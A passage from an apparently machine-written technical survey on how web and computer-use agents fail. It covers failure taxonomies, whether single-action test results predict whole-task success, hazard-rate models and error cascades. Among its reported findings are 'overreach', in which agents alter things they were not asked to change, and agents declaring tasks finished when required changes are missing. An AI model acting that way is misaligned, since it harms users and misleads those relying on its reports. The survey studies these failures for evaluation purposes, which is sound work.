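A developer would also prioritize different fixes depending on the column, since sliders come first in one and wrong targets in the other. The columns cover different sets of runs, and the language model had no separate categories for sliders and drags, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The program is also biased because it starts with a default category for each component, such as wrong value for a slider, and changes it if the run contains evidence for something else. Part of the 20.2% may therefore depend more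 on which tasks the agents failed than on what happened in the runs.

Repetition is the clearest example of a symptom that looks like a cause. A repeated-action loop ended 55.8% of the failed runs, but loops were common in every category, occurring in roughly 48% to 67% of the runs in each. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini had to reorder a column of cards to match a picture. It misread the picture, treated the cards as already in order, and spent all 20 steps reporting that the task was finished. Stopping the loop would have saved time, but the cards would still have been in the wrong order.

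Guan and colleagues used the repetition category only when they found no more specific mechanism, so it is partly a residual category, like "other or unclear". Together the two categories contain 19.6% of the runs. Even with 97 component types and full records, the program found no specific mechanism for about one failure in five.

The more specific labels can be wrong too. The researchers wrote explanations for 20 representative failures and had a second language model try to refute them, which changed the category of five. In one of these, an apparent failure to set a precise value was actually an agent repeatedly stepping a number in the wrong direction.

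### False beliefs about what the agent has done

ComponentBench's tasks are short and its pages work as expected. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks on websites that sometimes malfunction. They ran each of 519 tasks on seven sites twice, once normally and once with a fault that a competent user could recover from, such as a temporary server error, an ignored click or a "Saved" message for a change that the server never stored. The faults lowered the pass rates of six text-based agents by an average of 22.9 percentage points. On a subset of 140 tasks, people's first-attempt pass rate fell by 10.0 points.

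The researchers then classified 3,037 failed runs from the faulty condition, including runs by three agents that saw only screenshots. Of the text-based agents' failures, 75% were "belief failures", in which the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Another 7% were action failures, such as repeating the same action without progress.

In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to a shop. It performed each step correctly but received a false confirmation, then declared the task done without checking the order's status. A fault tree needs an AND gate to represent this failure, because it required both the false confirmation and the missing check.

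The 75% figure does not apply to ordinary websites, because the researchers designed the faults to expose weaknesses of this kind. But false confirmations account for only about a sixth of the text-based agents' failed runs, so the result does not depend on them alone. The researchers also inferred the agent's belief from its decision to finish, so an agent that knew it had failed and gave up in the same way would be counted in the same category.

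The results for screenshot-only agents support the list of actions more strongly, since 57% of their failures were action failures, nearly all of them repetition. These agents often could not operate the page at all. As agents get better at operating pages, more of their failures may involve things not on the list.

The remaining 18% of the text-based agents' failures were "overreach", in which the agent made every required change but also altered something it should have left alone. Golden logs are weak at detecting this because they list what a correct run contains. If an agent orders the right laptop and also deletes the customer's saved addresses, its log still has every required entry. Li and Waldo do include one single-action test for overreach, in which a switch is already off and the agent must leave it alone.

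Yin and colleagues left out another 432 failed runs that fitted none of their rules. Most of these runs ended without the agent declaring them finished. The published pass rates imply 2,091 failed runs for the text-based agents, of which the researchers classified 1,841. The missing 250 all belong to Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Including them in the total lowers the share of belief failures from 75% to about 66% for the six agents together, and from 78.5% to about 49% for Sonnet 4.6.

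### Planning, execution and the line between them

The best evidence for WebSuite's emphasis on actions comes from Aghzal and colleagues, who studied planning, execution and replanning after errors separately. They gave GPT-5 nano human-written plans for 104 tasks on live websites, which should have removed most planning errors, but it still completed only 36.4% of the tasks. Two other small models completed 29.2% and 17.3%. The researchers concluded that low-level execution was the main bottleneck.

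In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited runs that benchmarks had scored as failures and found nearly the opposite. Of the 122 genuine failures, 35.2% were failures in planning, 39.3% in checking results or responding to feedback, and only 13.9% in execution.

The studies used different definitions as well as different models and tasks. Aghzal and colleagues count the repetition of a failed action as an execution problem. Dong and colleagues count it as a planning failure if the agent has no alternative strategy, and as a feedback failure if the agent has a workable plan but does not notice that its action changed nothing. In one run, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times on an unchanging page. Dong and colleagues classified this as a feedback failure, but Aghzal and colleagues would have classified it as an execution problem.

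The same overlap appears in other studies. *Agent S* (2024) reviewed 39 execution errors on desktop tasks and traced 46% of them to errors in planning or in grounding, which means matching an intended target to an element on the screen. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) allowed several labels per failed task. On the OSWorld benchmark, its four categories applied to 82.6%, 73.1%, 67.1% and 27.5% of cases, so failed tasks averaged at least two and a half labels each. Multiple labels are reasonable if a task fails in several ways, but the percentages then overlap, so a developer cannot add them up to see how many failures a repair would remove.

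Even a single click can involve several decisions. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* divided SeeAct's choice of each action into stages and tested the agent on 490 actions from Mind2Web, a benchmark built from recorded human sessions. With GPT-4o, accuracy was 70.2% after the agent described its next action, 62.9% after it matched the description to an element, and 48.8% after the final selection.

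The last drop came largely from SeeAct's design. SeeAct processes sections of a page separately and can propose an action for each one, even if the right target is elsewhere. It then takes the first usable proposal. When the researchers had a language model compare the proposals instead, accuracy rose to 54.3%. A log would record the mistakes at this stage as wrong clicks, although the agent had often identified the right element and then discarded it.

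### Failures that are not the agent's

The same study shows that checking an agent against a fixed list of correct actions can count reasonable actions as errors. Mind2Web accepts only one recorded path for each task. When the researchers manually examined the errors of an agent using Gemini 1.5 Pro, 39.2% were reasonable alternatives, such as searching for shoes instead of filtering for them. Another 11.4% involved a different choice or order of filters, and 7.6% were probably labeling mistakes in the benchmark. So more than half of the supposed errors did not show that the agent had done anything wrong.

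WebSuite is less exposed to this problem because it compares logs only after a run has failed. But if the shop had a category menu, an agent could use it to find the laptop and then fail at the shipping form. The comparison would show a missing search as well as a faulty form, although the missing search did not contribute to the failure.

The judgment of whether a run succeeded can also be wrong. Lù and colleagues had experts review 1,302 runs from five benchmarks. The benchmarks' scoring rules accepted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful. In one example, the expected answer was "Acadia National Park", and the rules would reject a full sentence that gave the park's name. The opposite error was less common, but the experts judged 16.2% of the runs that the rules accepted to be failures. Such errors can change rankings, as on WebArena, where Qwen2.5-VL ranked above GPT-4o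 under the rules but below it in the experts' judgment.

These figures are compatible with the finding by Dong and colleagues that 15.3% of failure verdicts were wrong, because Lù and colleagues measured a different error, the share of real successes that the rules missed. The two studies are not fully independent, since 93 of the 150 runs that Dong and colleagues audited came from the collection that Lù and colleagues had assembled.

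Dong and colleagues also found that the errors differed by benchmark. None of the 24 audited WorkArena verdicts was wrong. On WebArena, 5 of 23 rejected runs had succeeded. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, 5 of 23 tasks were broken, some by dead search engines or CAPTCHAs, the tests that sites use to block automated visitors. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

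Faults of the site are harder to separate from faults of the agent. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* points out that developers build pages for people to look at, so an agent may receive an incomplete or inconsistent version, and that login prompts can interrupt the agent partway through a task. Li and Waldo ran into this problem in their own shop. Natbot could not use an icon button until they added a text label to the button's code. Before the change, a log would have recorded a failed click by the agent. They fixed the website, but an agent that read screenshots might not have needed the fix.

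### What a usable list needs

A usable list of failure types needs a category for failures that fit no other type, and the runs in it have to stay in the total. The 432 runs that Yin and colleagues left out show how much this can matter for individual agents. A large number of runs in this category is also a sign that the list is missing something. WebSuite's log comparison has no such category, because any failed run will lack some expected log entry and the evaluator can always attribute the failure to an action.

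A set of failure categories also needs a rule for runs that fit more than one. Yin and colleagues apply their rules in a fixed order and keep the first match, which prevents double counting but makes the result depend on the order. Their category for repeated errors in selecting page elements contains no runs, because every run that qualified had already matched an earlier rule. Dong and colleagues instead assign each run to the earliest failure that made it unsuccessful, which follows the causes more closely but requires a judgment about what caused what.

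Finally, the list needs higher-level causes, such as a misread goal, a missing check or an unsuitable interface. These work better in a separate column than as extra entries in the list of actions. For the agent that reads "M3" as "M3 Pro", the action column would contain the click on the wrong product, and the cause column would contain the misread instruction. The run would count once in each column, and the developer would know that improving how the agent clicks will not fix the failure.

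The cause column will be less reliable than the action column, because a log records actions but not the reasons for them. Dong and colleagues had two language models label the same 150 runs using the same written rules. The models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.71 on whether a run had really failed but only 0.41 on why.

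## Whether success on single actions predicts success on whole tasks

WebSuite tests single actions to show developers what holds an agent back in whole tasks. This works only if an agent performs an action about as well in the middle of a task as when the action is tested alone. In that case, multiplying the agent's success rates on each of a task's actions should give its success rate on the whole task.

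### The chain rule

The multiplication is always valid if the right rates go into it. Suppose that an agent attempts the laptop order 100 times. It finds the laptop in 90 runs, opens the right result in 72 of those, gets the laptop into the cart in 54 of those and completes the shipping form in 27 of those. The success rates at the four steps are 90/100, 72/90, 54/72 and 27/54. Their product is 27/100, because each numerator cancels the next denominator. In general, if S1 to Sn are the events that the agent completes steps 1 to n, then

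P(S1 and … and Sn) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × … × P(Sn | S1, …, Sn−1).

By the chain rule of probability, the chance that every step in a task succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. This holds however strongly the steps influence one another. If an evaluator takes all the rates from the same runs, their product must equal the whole-task rate, so the match is not evidence that success on single actions predicts success on whole tasks.

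The further assumption of independence is that the success rate from an isolated test of the shipping form can replace P(S4 | S1, S2, S3), the success rate among runs that reach the form. Strictly, this requires both that success at the earlier steps does not change the chance of success at the form and that the test presents the same form under the same conditions as the task.

An agent's success rate on an isolated action can be higher or lower than its rate on the same action within a whole task. After three steps, the agent has a longer history and more instructions to keep track of, which can make the form harder to fill in. But only some runs reach the form, and an agent that has found and opened the right laptop has probably read the order correctly, so it is more likely than average to get the rest right.

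Guan and colleagues assume that interactions fail independently when they explain why component tests matter. They estimate that a task with five critical interactions, each 80% reliable, has a success ceiling of about 33% (0.8⁵ = 0.328). They call this a "simple independence approximation" and leave it to future work to check how well component scores predict success on whole workflows. Without this assumption, the task's success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. It is 80% if all the failures fall in the same runs, and 0% if each interaction fails in a different fifth of the runs.

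### The calculation on WebSuite's results

Li and Waldo ran both agents eight times on each single-action test and on each shopping task. The prediction in the table below is the product of the agent's success rates on the single-action tests for the actions in the task. The agent searches using a text field and an icon button, then clicks a link to open the result. It then either clicks a button to add the laptop and fills in a "complex form" for shipping, or chooses the laptop's options on a page classed as a "basic form".

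| Agent and task | Isolated rates below 100% | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| natbot, order | Complex form 12.5% | 12.5% | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| natbot, add to cart | Basic form 25% | 25% | 8 of 8 |
| SeeAct, order | Icon button 87.5%, link 37.5%, complex form 0% | 0% | 0 of 8 |
| SeeAct, add to cart | Icon button 87.5%, link 37.5%, basic form 87.5% | 29% | 0 of 8 |

The prediction for natbot's order is exactly right, but this is weaker support than it seems because four of the five rates are 100%. The calculation therefore tests only whether natbot fails at complex forms as often within the task as it does when tested on them alone. The exact match also took some luck, since even with a true success rate of 12.5%, natbot would succeed exactly once in eight runs only 39% of the time.

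The prediction for SeeAct's order also matches the result, but the agent failed at a different step from the one the prediction was based on. The prediction is zero because SeeAct never completed a complex form in isolation. In the task, all eight runs stopped at the search results, before reaching the form. A developer who relied on the prediction would have repaired the form-filling first, and the agent would still have failed every order.

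Based on only the icon button and the link, SeeAct's predicted success rate on the add-to-cart task is about 33%. Including the options page lowers it to 29%. SeeAct failed all eight attempts, which would happen about 4% of the time if its true success rate were 33%. Links account for much of the gap, since SeeAct clicked the right link in 3 of 8 isolated trials and in none of its 13 attempts during tasks. If links were equally hard in both settings, all three successes would fall among the isolated trials about 4% of the time (one-sided Fisher exact test).

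The contrast is smaller than Li and Waldo suggest. They describe SeeAct's isolated performance on links as high, but it is only 37.5% in their own table, so SeeAct had trouble with links even in isolation.

natbot's basic form went the other way, with 2 successes in 8 trials alone and 8 in 8 during the task. Such a large difference is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.007 in a two-sided test), but it may not mean that natbot does better in context. The trial counts show that the "basic form" in the task is the page where the agent picks the laptop's options, which it does with buttons. Li and Waldo do not describe the form in the isolated test. If that form required typing, the two rates measure different skills under one label.

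Eight trials can reveal a difference this large, but they are too few to confirm a prediction. With one success in eight, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from below 1% to about 53%. With three, it runs from about 9% to 76%. The trials also repeat the same few pages. SeeAct's 13 failures all occurred on one shop's results page, so they are strong evidence about that page but much weaker evidence about links in general.

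### Larger tests with composed tasks

Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023). They built CompWoB, a set of 50 tasks that each join two to eight small tasks from MiniWoB with phrases such as "and then". An agent might have to tick some checkboxes, enter a password and close a dialog window. The agents had training data or worked examples for the small tasks but not for the combinations, and each attempted every combination 100 times.

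Furuta and colleagues' best agent, HTML-T5++, succeeded on 95.2% of attempts at the small tasks and 61.5% at the combinations. Multiplying the agent's success rates on the parts of each combination gives an average predicted success rate of about 99% across all 50 combinations. Forty combinations contain only easy tasks, and the agent had a 100% success rate on each of those tasks. The other ten each include one task of medium difficulty, and the agent scored at least 94% on each of these medium tasks.

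The product was better at ranking the combinations. Its correlation with the observed success rate, averaged over five agents, was 0.69, so combinations with harder parts tended to be harder. Success also fell as the instructions got longer (a correlation of −0.58) and as the page's structure got deeper (−0.43). In many failed runs, agents skipped a necessary step.

In a second version of CompWoB, Furuta and colleagues reversed the order in which the instructions mentioned the parts, for example "do B, after doing A", but left the work itself unchanged. The product of the success rates on the individual parts is the same for both versions, but the average success rate of the agents trained on the small tasks fell from 54.8% to 31.0%. Part of the difficulty therefore lay in understanding the combined instruction, which tests of single parts cannot measure.

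These agents are now old, but later tests on phones and desktops have also found a gap. In *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System*, Guo, Miao and colleagues (2025) gave phone agents the same tasks either as one combined instruction or as a series of subtasks that a person had prepared. Success in the second condition still required every subtask to go right, so the difference between the conditions measures how much handling the combination lowers the success rate. An agent called M3A succeeded on 57% of tasks with the combined instruction and 80% with the subtasks. UI-TARS, a smaller model trained to operate screens, succeeded on 11% and 60%. Better tapping and typing would therefore have addressed less than half of UI-TARS's failures with the combined instruction.

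Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *JarvisGUI*, found results that seem to support the product. They tested six models on 118 single tasks and on 150 combinations across Android, Windows and Ubuntu, with an average of 2.9 subtasks each. Raising a model's single-task success rate to the power of 2.9 gives a rough prediction:

| Model | Single tasks (%) | Predicted for combinations (%) | Observed for combinations (%) | Subtasks completed within combinations (%) |
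|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOLO2 | 42.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 19.0 |
| GUI-Owl | 39.0 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 37.3 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| UI-Venus | 37.3 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 35.6 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 18.1 |
| MAI-UI | 28.8 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 16.1 |

Most of the predictions are close, but the last column shows that this is not because subtasks succeed independently. HOLO2 completed 42.4% of single tasks but only 19.0% of the subtasks within combinations. If those successes had been independent, it would have completed fewer than 1% of the combinations. It completed 8% because the successes were concentrated in the same runs. The product of the single-task rates was accurate because this concentration offset the greater difficulty of subtasks in combination.

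Some of the concentration arises because some combinations are easier than others. HOLO2 completed 16% of the combinations on a single device but 2% of those that passed results between devices. The six models' results are also not independent, because Chen and colleagues had one planning model choose the actions for all of them. The models in the table only located the targets on the screen.

### Does the error rate stay constant through a task?

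A simpler model gives every part of a task the same chance of failure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to data from METR, a research organization that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. METR's 170 tasks involve software and research work, and their length is the time a person needs for them. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of human work is the same however far it has come. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

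S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

The model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. One explanation for this pattern is that tasks consist of many independent subtasks and that failing any of them fails the task. This is the chain in WebSuite's claim, with each link equally likely to fail.

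Ord reversed this position in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Every agent had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, which suggests that agents become less likely to fail the further they get. People had a k of about 0.37.

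But a curve like this can also come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as Ord had already noted in 2025. Suppose an agent never fails on half of its tasks and has a 50% chance of failing at each step of the others. Its success rates on tasks of one, two and three steps are 75%, 62.5% and 56.25%. Dividing each rate by the one before gives a success rate of 83% for the second step and 90% for the third. The agent appears to improve as it goes, although its chance of failing at each step stays the same throughout any given task.

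Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curves used in these analyses cannot rule out even a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. If the hazard is constant within each task, two 30-minute runs carry the same total risk as one 60-minute run at the same difficulty. The share of 30-minute tasks on which two runs both succeed should then equal the success rate on 60-minute tasks. If the hazard rises, that share should be higher than the 60-minute success rate, because neither short run includes the riskier second half-hour.

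Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older data release, the results pointed to a rising hazard for each of the five strongest models. In the newer release, they did so for three of the five models that Zhao could test in the same way, and for none of ten models when the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on.

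The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that a long task is like a short one continued. The same results would appear if longer tasks were harder for AI in ways that the time humans take doesn't capture. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Under a constant hazard, an agent that succeeded on 95% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on 46% of 30-minute ones.

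So there is no good evidence for a constant error rate per minute, and human minutes are a poor substitute for clicks anyway. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) measures failure closer to the step level, on 30 kinds of phone task. It gives the failure rate at each subgoal among the runs that reached it, which is the conditional rate that the chain rule requires. In many tasks, failures were concentrated at particular subgoals, such as the second subgoal when the agent had to find a liked video on the video app Bilibili. Subgoal failure rates are more useful to a developer than an average rate because they show where runs fail.

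### One model behind every action

Because one model chooses all of an agent's actions, a single misreading can cause errors at several steps of the same run, even if none of those errors causes another. Suppose the agent misreads "M3" as "M3 Pro" in 20% of runs, gets the search, the result and the cart check wrong in those runs, and makes no mistakes in the others. Each of the three steps succeeds 80% of the time. Multiplying these rates predicts that 51% of orders will succeed, but 80% do.

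A cascade can also make failures cluster. Suppose instead that in 20% of runs the agent opens the neighboring laptop by accident and then approves the wrong cart because it relies on its history.

If an evaluator recorded only whether the agent opened the right result and whether it checked the cart correctly, the data would be identical in both cases, with the two steps failing in the same 20% of runs and succeeding in the other 80%. The chain rule does not help to distinguish the cases, because its rates after the first step cover only runs in which every earlier step succeeded, and the cases differ only in runs in which an earlier step failed.

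Other data can separate these explanations. If the agent had already typed "M3 Pro" into the search box, the later click on the wrong result cannot have caused that error. An evaluator could also give the agent the same order with no history and a cart that already contains the M3 Pro. If the agent approves the cart about as often as before, the earlier click was not needed for the error. If it approves the cart less often, the history is the more likely cause. Rewording the order as "M3, not M3 Pro" would test the misreading directly, since it should reduce all three errors if the misreading caused them.

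Repeated runs of a task start afresh, so an error in one run cannot cascade into the next. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous, meaning that the AI system either always succeeded or always failed at the task. If the runs were independent, about 60% would be. Something that the runs share, such as the model, the task or its wording, must therefore affect the outcome. This doesn't establish that a shared cause also links the errors within a single run, but a developer could look for such a cause by checking whether the same late error recurs in runs without the early one.

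A gain from splitting up a task is harder to interpret. When Guo and colleagues gave agents one subtask at a time, they removed the long instruction, which the agent could misread, and reduced the need to keep track of earlier steps. UI-TARS gained 49 percentage points, but either change could explain this. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would have to keep the full instruction and clear the history in one set of runs, and do the reverse in another.

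## How one action error leads to another

An early error can affect a later step through the website and everything stored on it, or through the history that the agent reads before it chooses its next action. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, represent these separately as an environment state s_t and an agent-visible history h_t at each step t. An error usually affects later steps through both at once.

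An action error can affect later actions through the state of the website or through the agent's history, and these two routes need different repairs. If the agent opens the page for the wrong laptop, clicking the back button returns it to the right page but leaves the error in the history. If the agent has added the wrong laptop to the cart, clearing the history removes the record of the error but leaves the laptop in the cart.

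### One failed order, step by step

Suppose the agent has to order the M3 laptop without extras, and it understands the order correctly.

| Step | What the agent does | What an earlier error contributes | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the M3 laptop | Nothing | None |
| 2 | Aims at the M3 but clicks the M3 Pro beside it | Nothing | Primary |
| 3 | Leaves a preselected warranty in place, because the checkbox is missing from its accessibility tree | World: only the M3 Pro's page has this checkbox | Secondary |
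| 4 | Clicks "Add to cart" accurately | World: the button belongs to the M3 Pro | Command |
| 5 | Approves a cart that lists the M3 Pro | History: an entry records that it opened the M3 | Primary, but likelier because of step 2 |
| 6 | Fills in the right address and clicks "Place order" | World: the cart holds the wrong laptop | Command |

Five of the six steps look wrong compared with a correct run, but the clicks at steps 4 and 6 did what a click should do. Those clicks are command faults, so they can't be basic events in the fault tree. The analyst has to continue down the tree to the missed click at step 2, which put the agent on the wrong page.

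Step 5 is harder to classify. The failed cart check is a primary fault, because a cart check exists to catch earlier mistakes and should work even when a history entry is wrong. It therefore belongs in the tree as its own event. An analyst could still call it a secondary fault, because the misleading entry put the check under unusual conditions.

### Errors that travel through the world

The clearest measurement of the world route comes from programming rather than web tasks. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) collected 304 bugs from 54 Python projects and grouped them into 100 chains, each made up of bugs that affect overlapping parts of the code. Seven models attempted every bug in two conditions. In one, the agent received a repository in which the project's developers had correctly fixed the earlier bugs in the chain. In the other, it received the repository as its own earlier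 fixes had left it, but started a new conversation for each bug.

The average success rate per bug was 58.9% with the clean repository and 36.5% with the inherited one. The loss appeared in all 21 combinations of model and setup. It also grew along the chain, as these percentages for three-bug chains show:

| Model | Repository | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Clean | 61.2 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
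| GPT-5.5 | Inherited | 62.5 | 40.5 | 28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Clean | 60.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Inherited | 60.0 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Clean | 44.3 | 48.8 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Inherited | 44.7 | 24.7 | 15.1 |

The two conditions give nearly the same result on the first bug, which serves as a control because the agent has inherited nothing yet. The agents did better on the later bugs when the repository was clean, so those bugs are not harder in themselves.

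In one chain, the correct first fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. It later edited the right file correctly for another bug, but the test still failed because the earlier changes were missing. Similarly, a web agent can click accurately but on the wrong page. Omissions like this outnumbered unwanted changes by about nine to one in the failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single shared file.

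In the setup that kept the full record of each conversation, agents failed 663 times on second and third bugs. In 318 of these cases (48%), the same model had fixed the same bug in a clean repository, which suggests that inherited damage caused the failure. Some of the 318 may be due to chance, since an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next even when the repository is undamaged.

The agent fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains with clean repositories, only slightly more often than with inherited ones (17.0%). Inherited damage mostly adds failures to chains that already contain one. A strong cascade can therefore have little effect on a pass/fail score for the whole task.

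The size of the drop may not carry over to web tasks, because changes to code remain until someone reverts them, whereas a web agent can often leave a wrong page by following a link. The same design would still work on a shopping site. An evaluator could start the agent at the shipping form twice, once with a correct cart and once with the cart from its own earlier steps, and score only how well it handles the form and the cart check.

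### Errors that travel through the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the history route with a task that has no outside world. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first turn almost perfectly, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error.

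The researchers scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Correctly adding 12 to a wrong total therefore doesn't count as a new error, just as clicking "Add to cart" on the wrong page is only a command fault. Any decline in this score must come from new errors.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether such a decline comes from the growing length of the conversation or from earlier errors. They wrote artificial histories of the same length with different shares of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect after a fully correct history, so length alone did not explain the decline. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, because the model's own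 past errors make new ones more likely.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering resisted the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Merely asking Gemma 3 models to write out their steps did not make them resistant.

Web agents that reason before each action may therefore be less vulnerable than the older results suggest. They can also look at the page again, whereas in the addition task the running total exists only in the history. However, when Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs, they judged about 33% of the failures on the shopping benchmark WebShop to be similar to self-conditioning. They did not test this estimate with experiments on the runs.

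The labeled source of a history entry can affect whether a model rejects an error in it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then repeated the same claim elsewhere, labeled as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. With the most effective label, models explicitly rejected the claim more often by a statistically significant margin in 10 of 12 settings, with increases of 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, never rejected the arithmetic errors in its own reasoning, but it rejected 86.7% of them when they also appeared as memory entries.

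Repetition alone does not explain this. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim only 6.7 points more often when it was repeated inside the model's own reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. Models that already caught most of their own errors gained little from relabeling, and DeepSeek-R1 caught all of its errors under every label.

But the new labels barely changed the final answers, because the models often worked out the right result without mentioning the wrong claim. For a web agent, presenting "opened the M3 laptop" as a tool's record instead of the agent's own statement might make the mistake easier to spot without preventing many wrong orders. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues placed wrong claims in the memory given to Qwen2.5-72B. Telling the model to treat the memory as true raised the share of claims it adopted from 3.3% to 70%. A web agent could also become more likely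 to accept its earlier errors if its prompt presents the history as reliable.

In contrast to these results, Jin and colleagues found in ChainSWE that letting the agent keep its conversation from one bug to the next barely changed the average success rate, which was 36.9% with the history and 36.5% without it. GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2% to 46.8%. A history contains useful information as well as errors, so the two effects may cancel out. Damage to the repository accounted for nearly all of the loss in ChainSWE.

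### Labels for accumulated errors

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, looked for accumulated errors in complete agent runs. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers web, operating-system, database and robot-simulation tasks, with more than 3,100 runs. A language model sorted the failures into seven categories, which the researchers had based partly on FMEA. One category is "history error accumulation", in which an early mistake persists and distorts later steps.

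Despite its name, this category mixes the two routes. Its web example is an agent that keeps repeating a failed click. In its database example, an early table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis reuses that table. Each of those analyses could be correct apart from its input, and its wrong result would then be a command fault that reached the agent through its environment.

The labels were also assigned after the runs ended. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, HORIZON never restarts a run from an intermediate point, so its labels can't separate a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. The judge agreed closely with a human annotator on 40 runs (a kappa of 0.84), but both could be wrong about the cause.

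In one web run from HORIZON, the agent opened a dead address, saw the browser's error page and tried the same address twice more. The three failures may share a cause rather than each leading to the next, because a model that sees the same error page with the same goal may make the same choice each time, whatever its history contains.

### How quickly errors can multiply

Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert, supplies a worst-case answer. Ross and Bagnell proved the main result in 2010, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it. Suppose a learner disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε per step, measured in the situations that the expert encounters. Over T steps, with each step costing at most 1, the learner's expected total cost J(learner)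 satisfies

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of T because a mistake can take the learner to a state the expert never visited. The learner has no examples to copy there, so in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong too. The chance that the first mistake happens at any given step is at most about ε, and a first mistake at step t can spoil T − t + 1 steps, including step t itself. Summing ε(T − t + 1) over all steps gives εT(T + 1)/2.

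Recovery changes the calculation. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, in which u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

If the expert can return to a normal situation within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows only linearly with T. If one mistake can ruin every later step, u can be as large as T, and the cost can again grow with the square of T. Unlike the earlier bound, this one measures ε in the situations the learner itself reaches. Linear growth therefore requires that recovery be possible and that the learner act reliably after its own mistakes. DAgger, a method Ross and colleagues introduced, trains for this by letting the learner act, recording what the expert would have done in the situations the learner reached, and adding those examples to the training data.

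The table shows the expected number of bad steps for an agent with a 1% error rate:

| Length of task | Each error costs 1 step | Each error costs 3 steps | No recovery after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 40 steps | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7.2 |

Without recovery, only 18% of the 20-step runs contain any error, but those runs average about 11 bad steps each. In each run, the bad steps all stem from the first mistake, so a developer who counted every bad step in the log as a separate error would overestimate the number of errors about elevenfold.

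*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that, without further assumptions, no imitation learning algorithm can keep error from growing with the square of the task's length in the worst case, even if the learner can consult the expert. Linear growth therefore depends on the task allowing the agent to recover from mistakes.

Web agents do not learn only by imitation, so these formulas don't predict their failure rates. But the distinction between the two error rates still applies. WebSuite's single-action tests start from a clean page, so they measure errors only in the situations a correct run would reach.

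### How well agents recover

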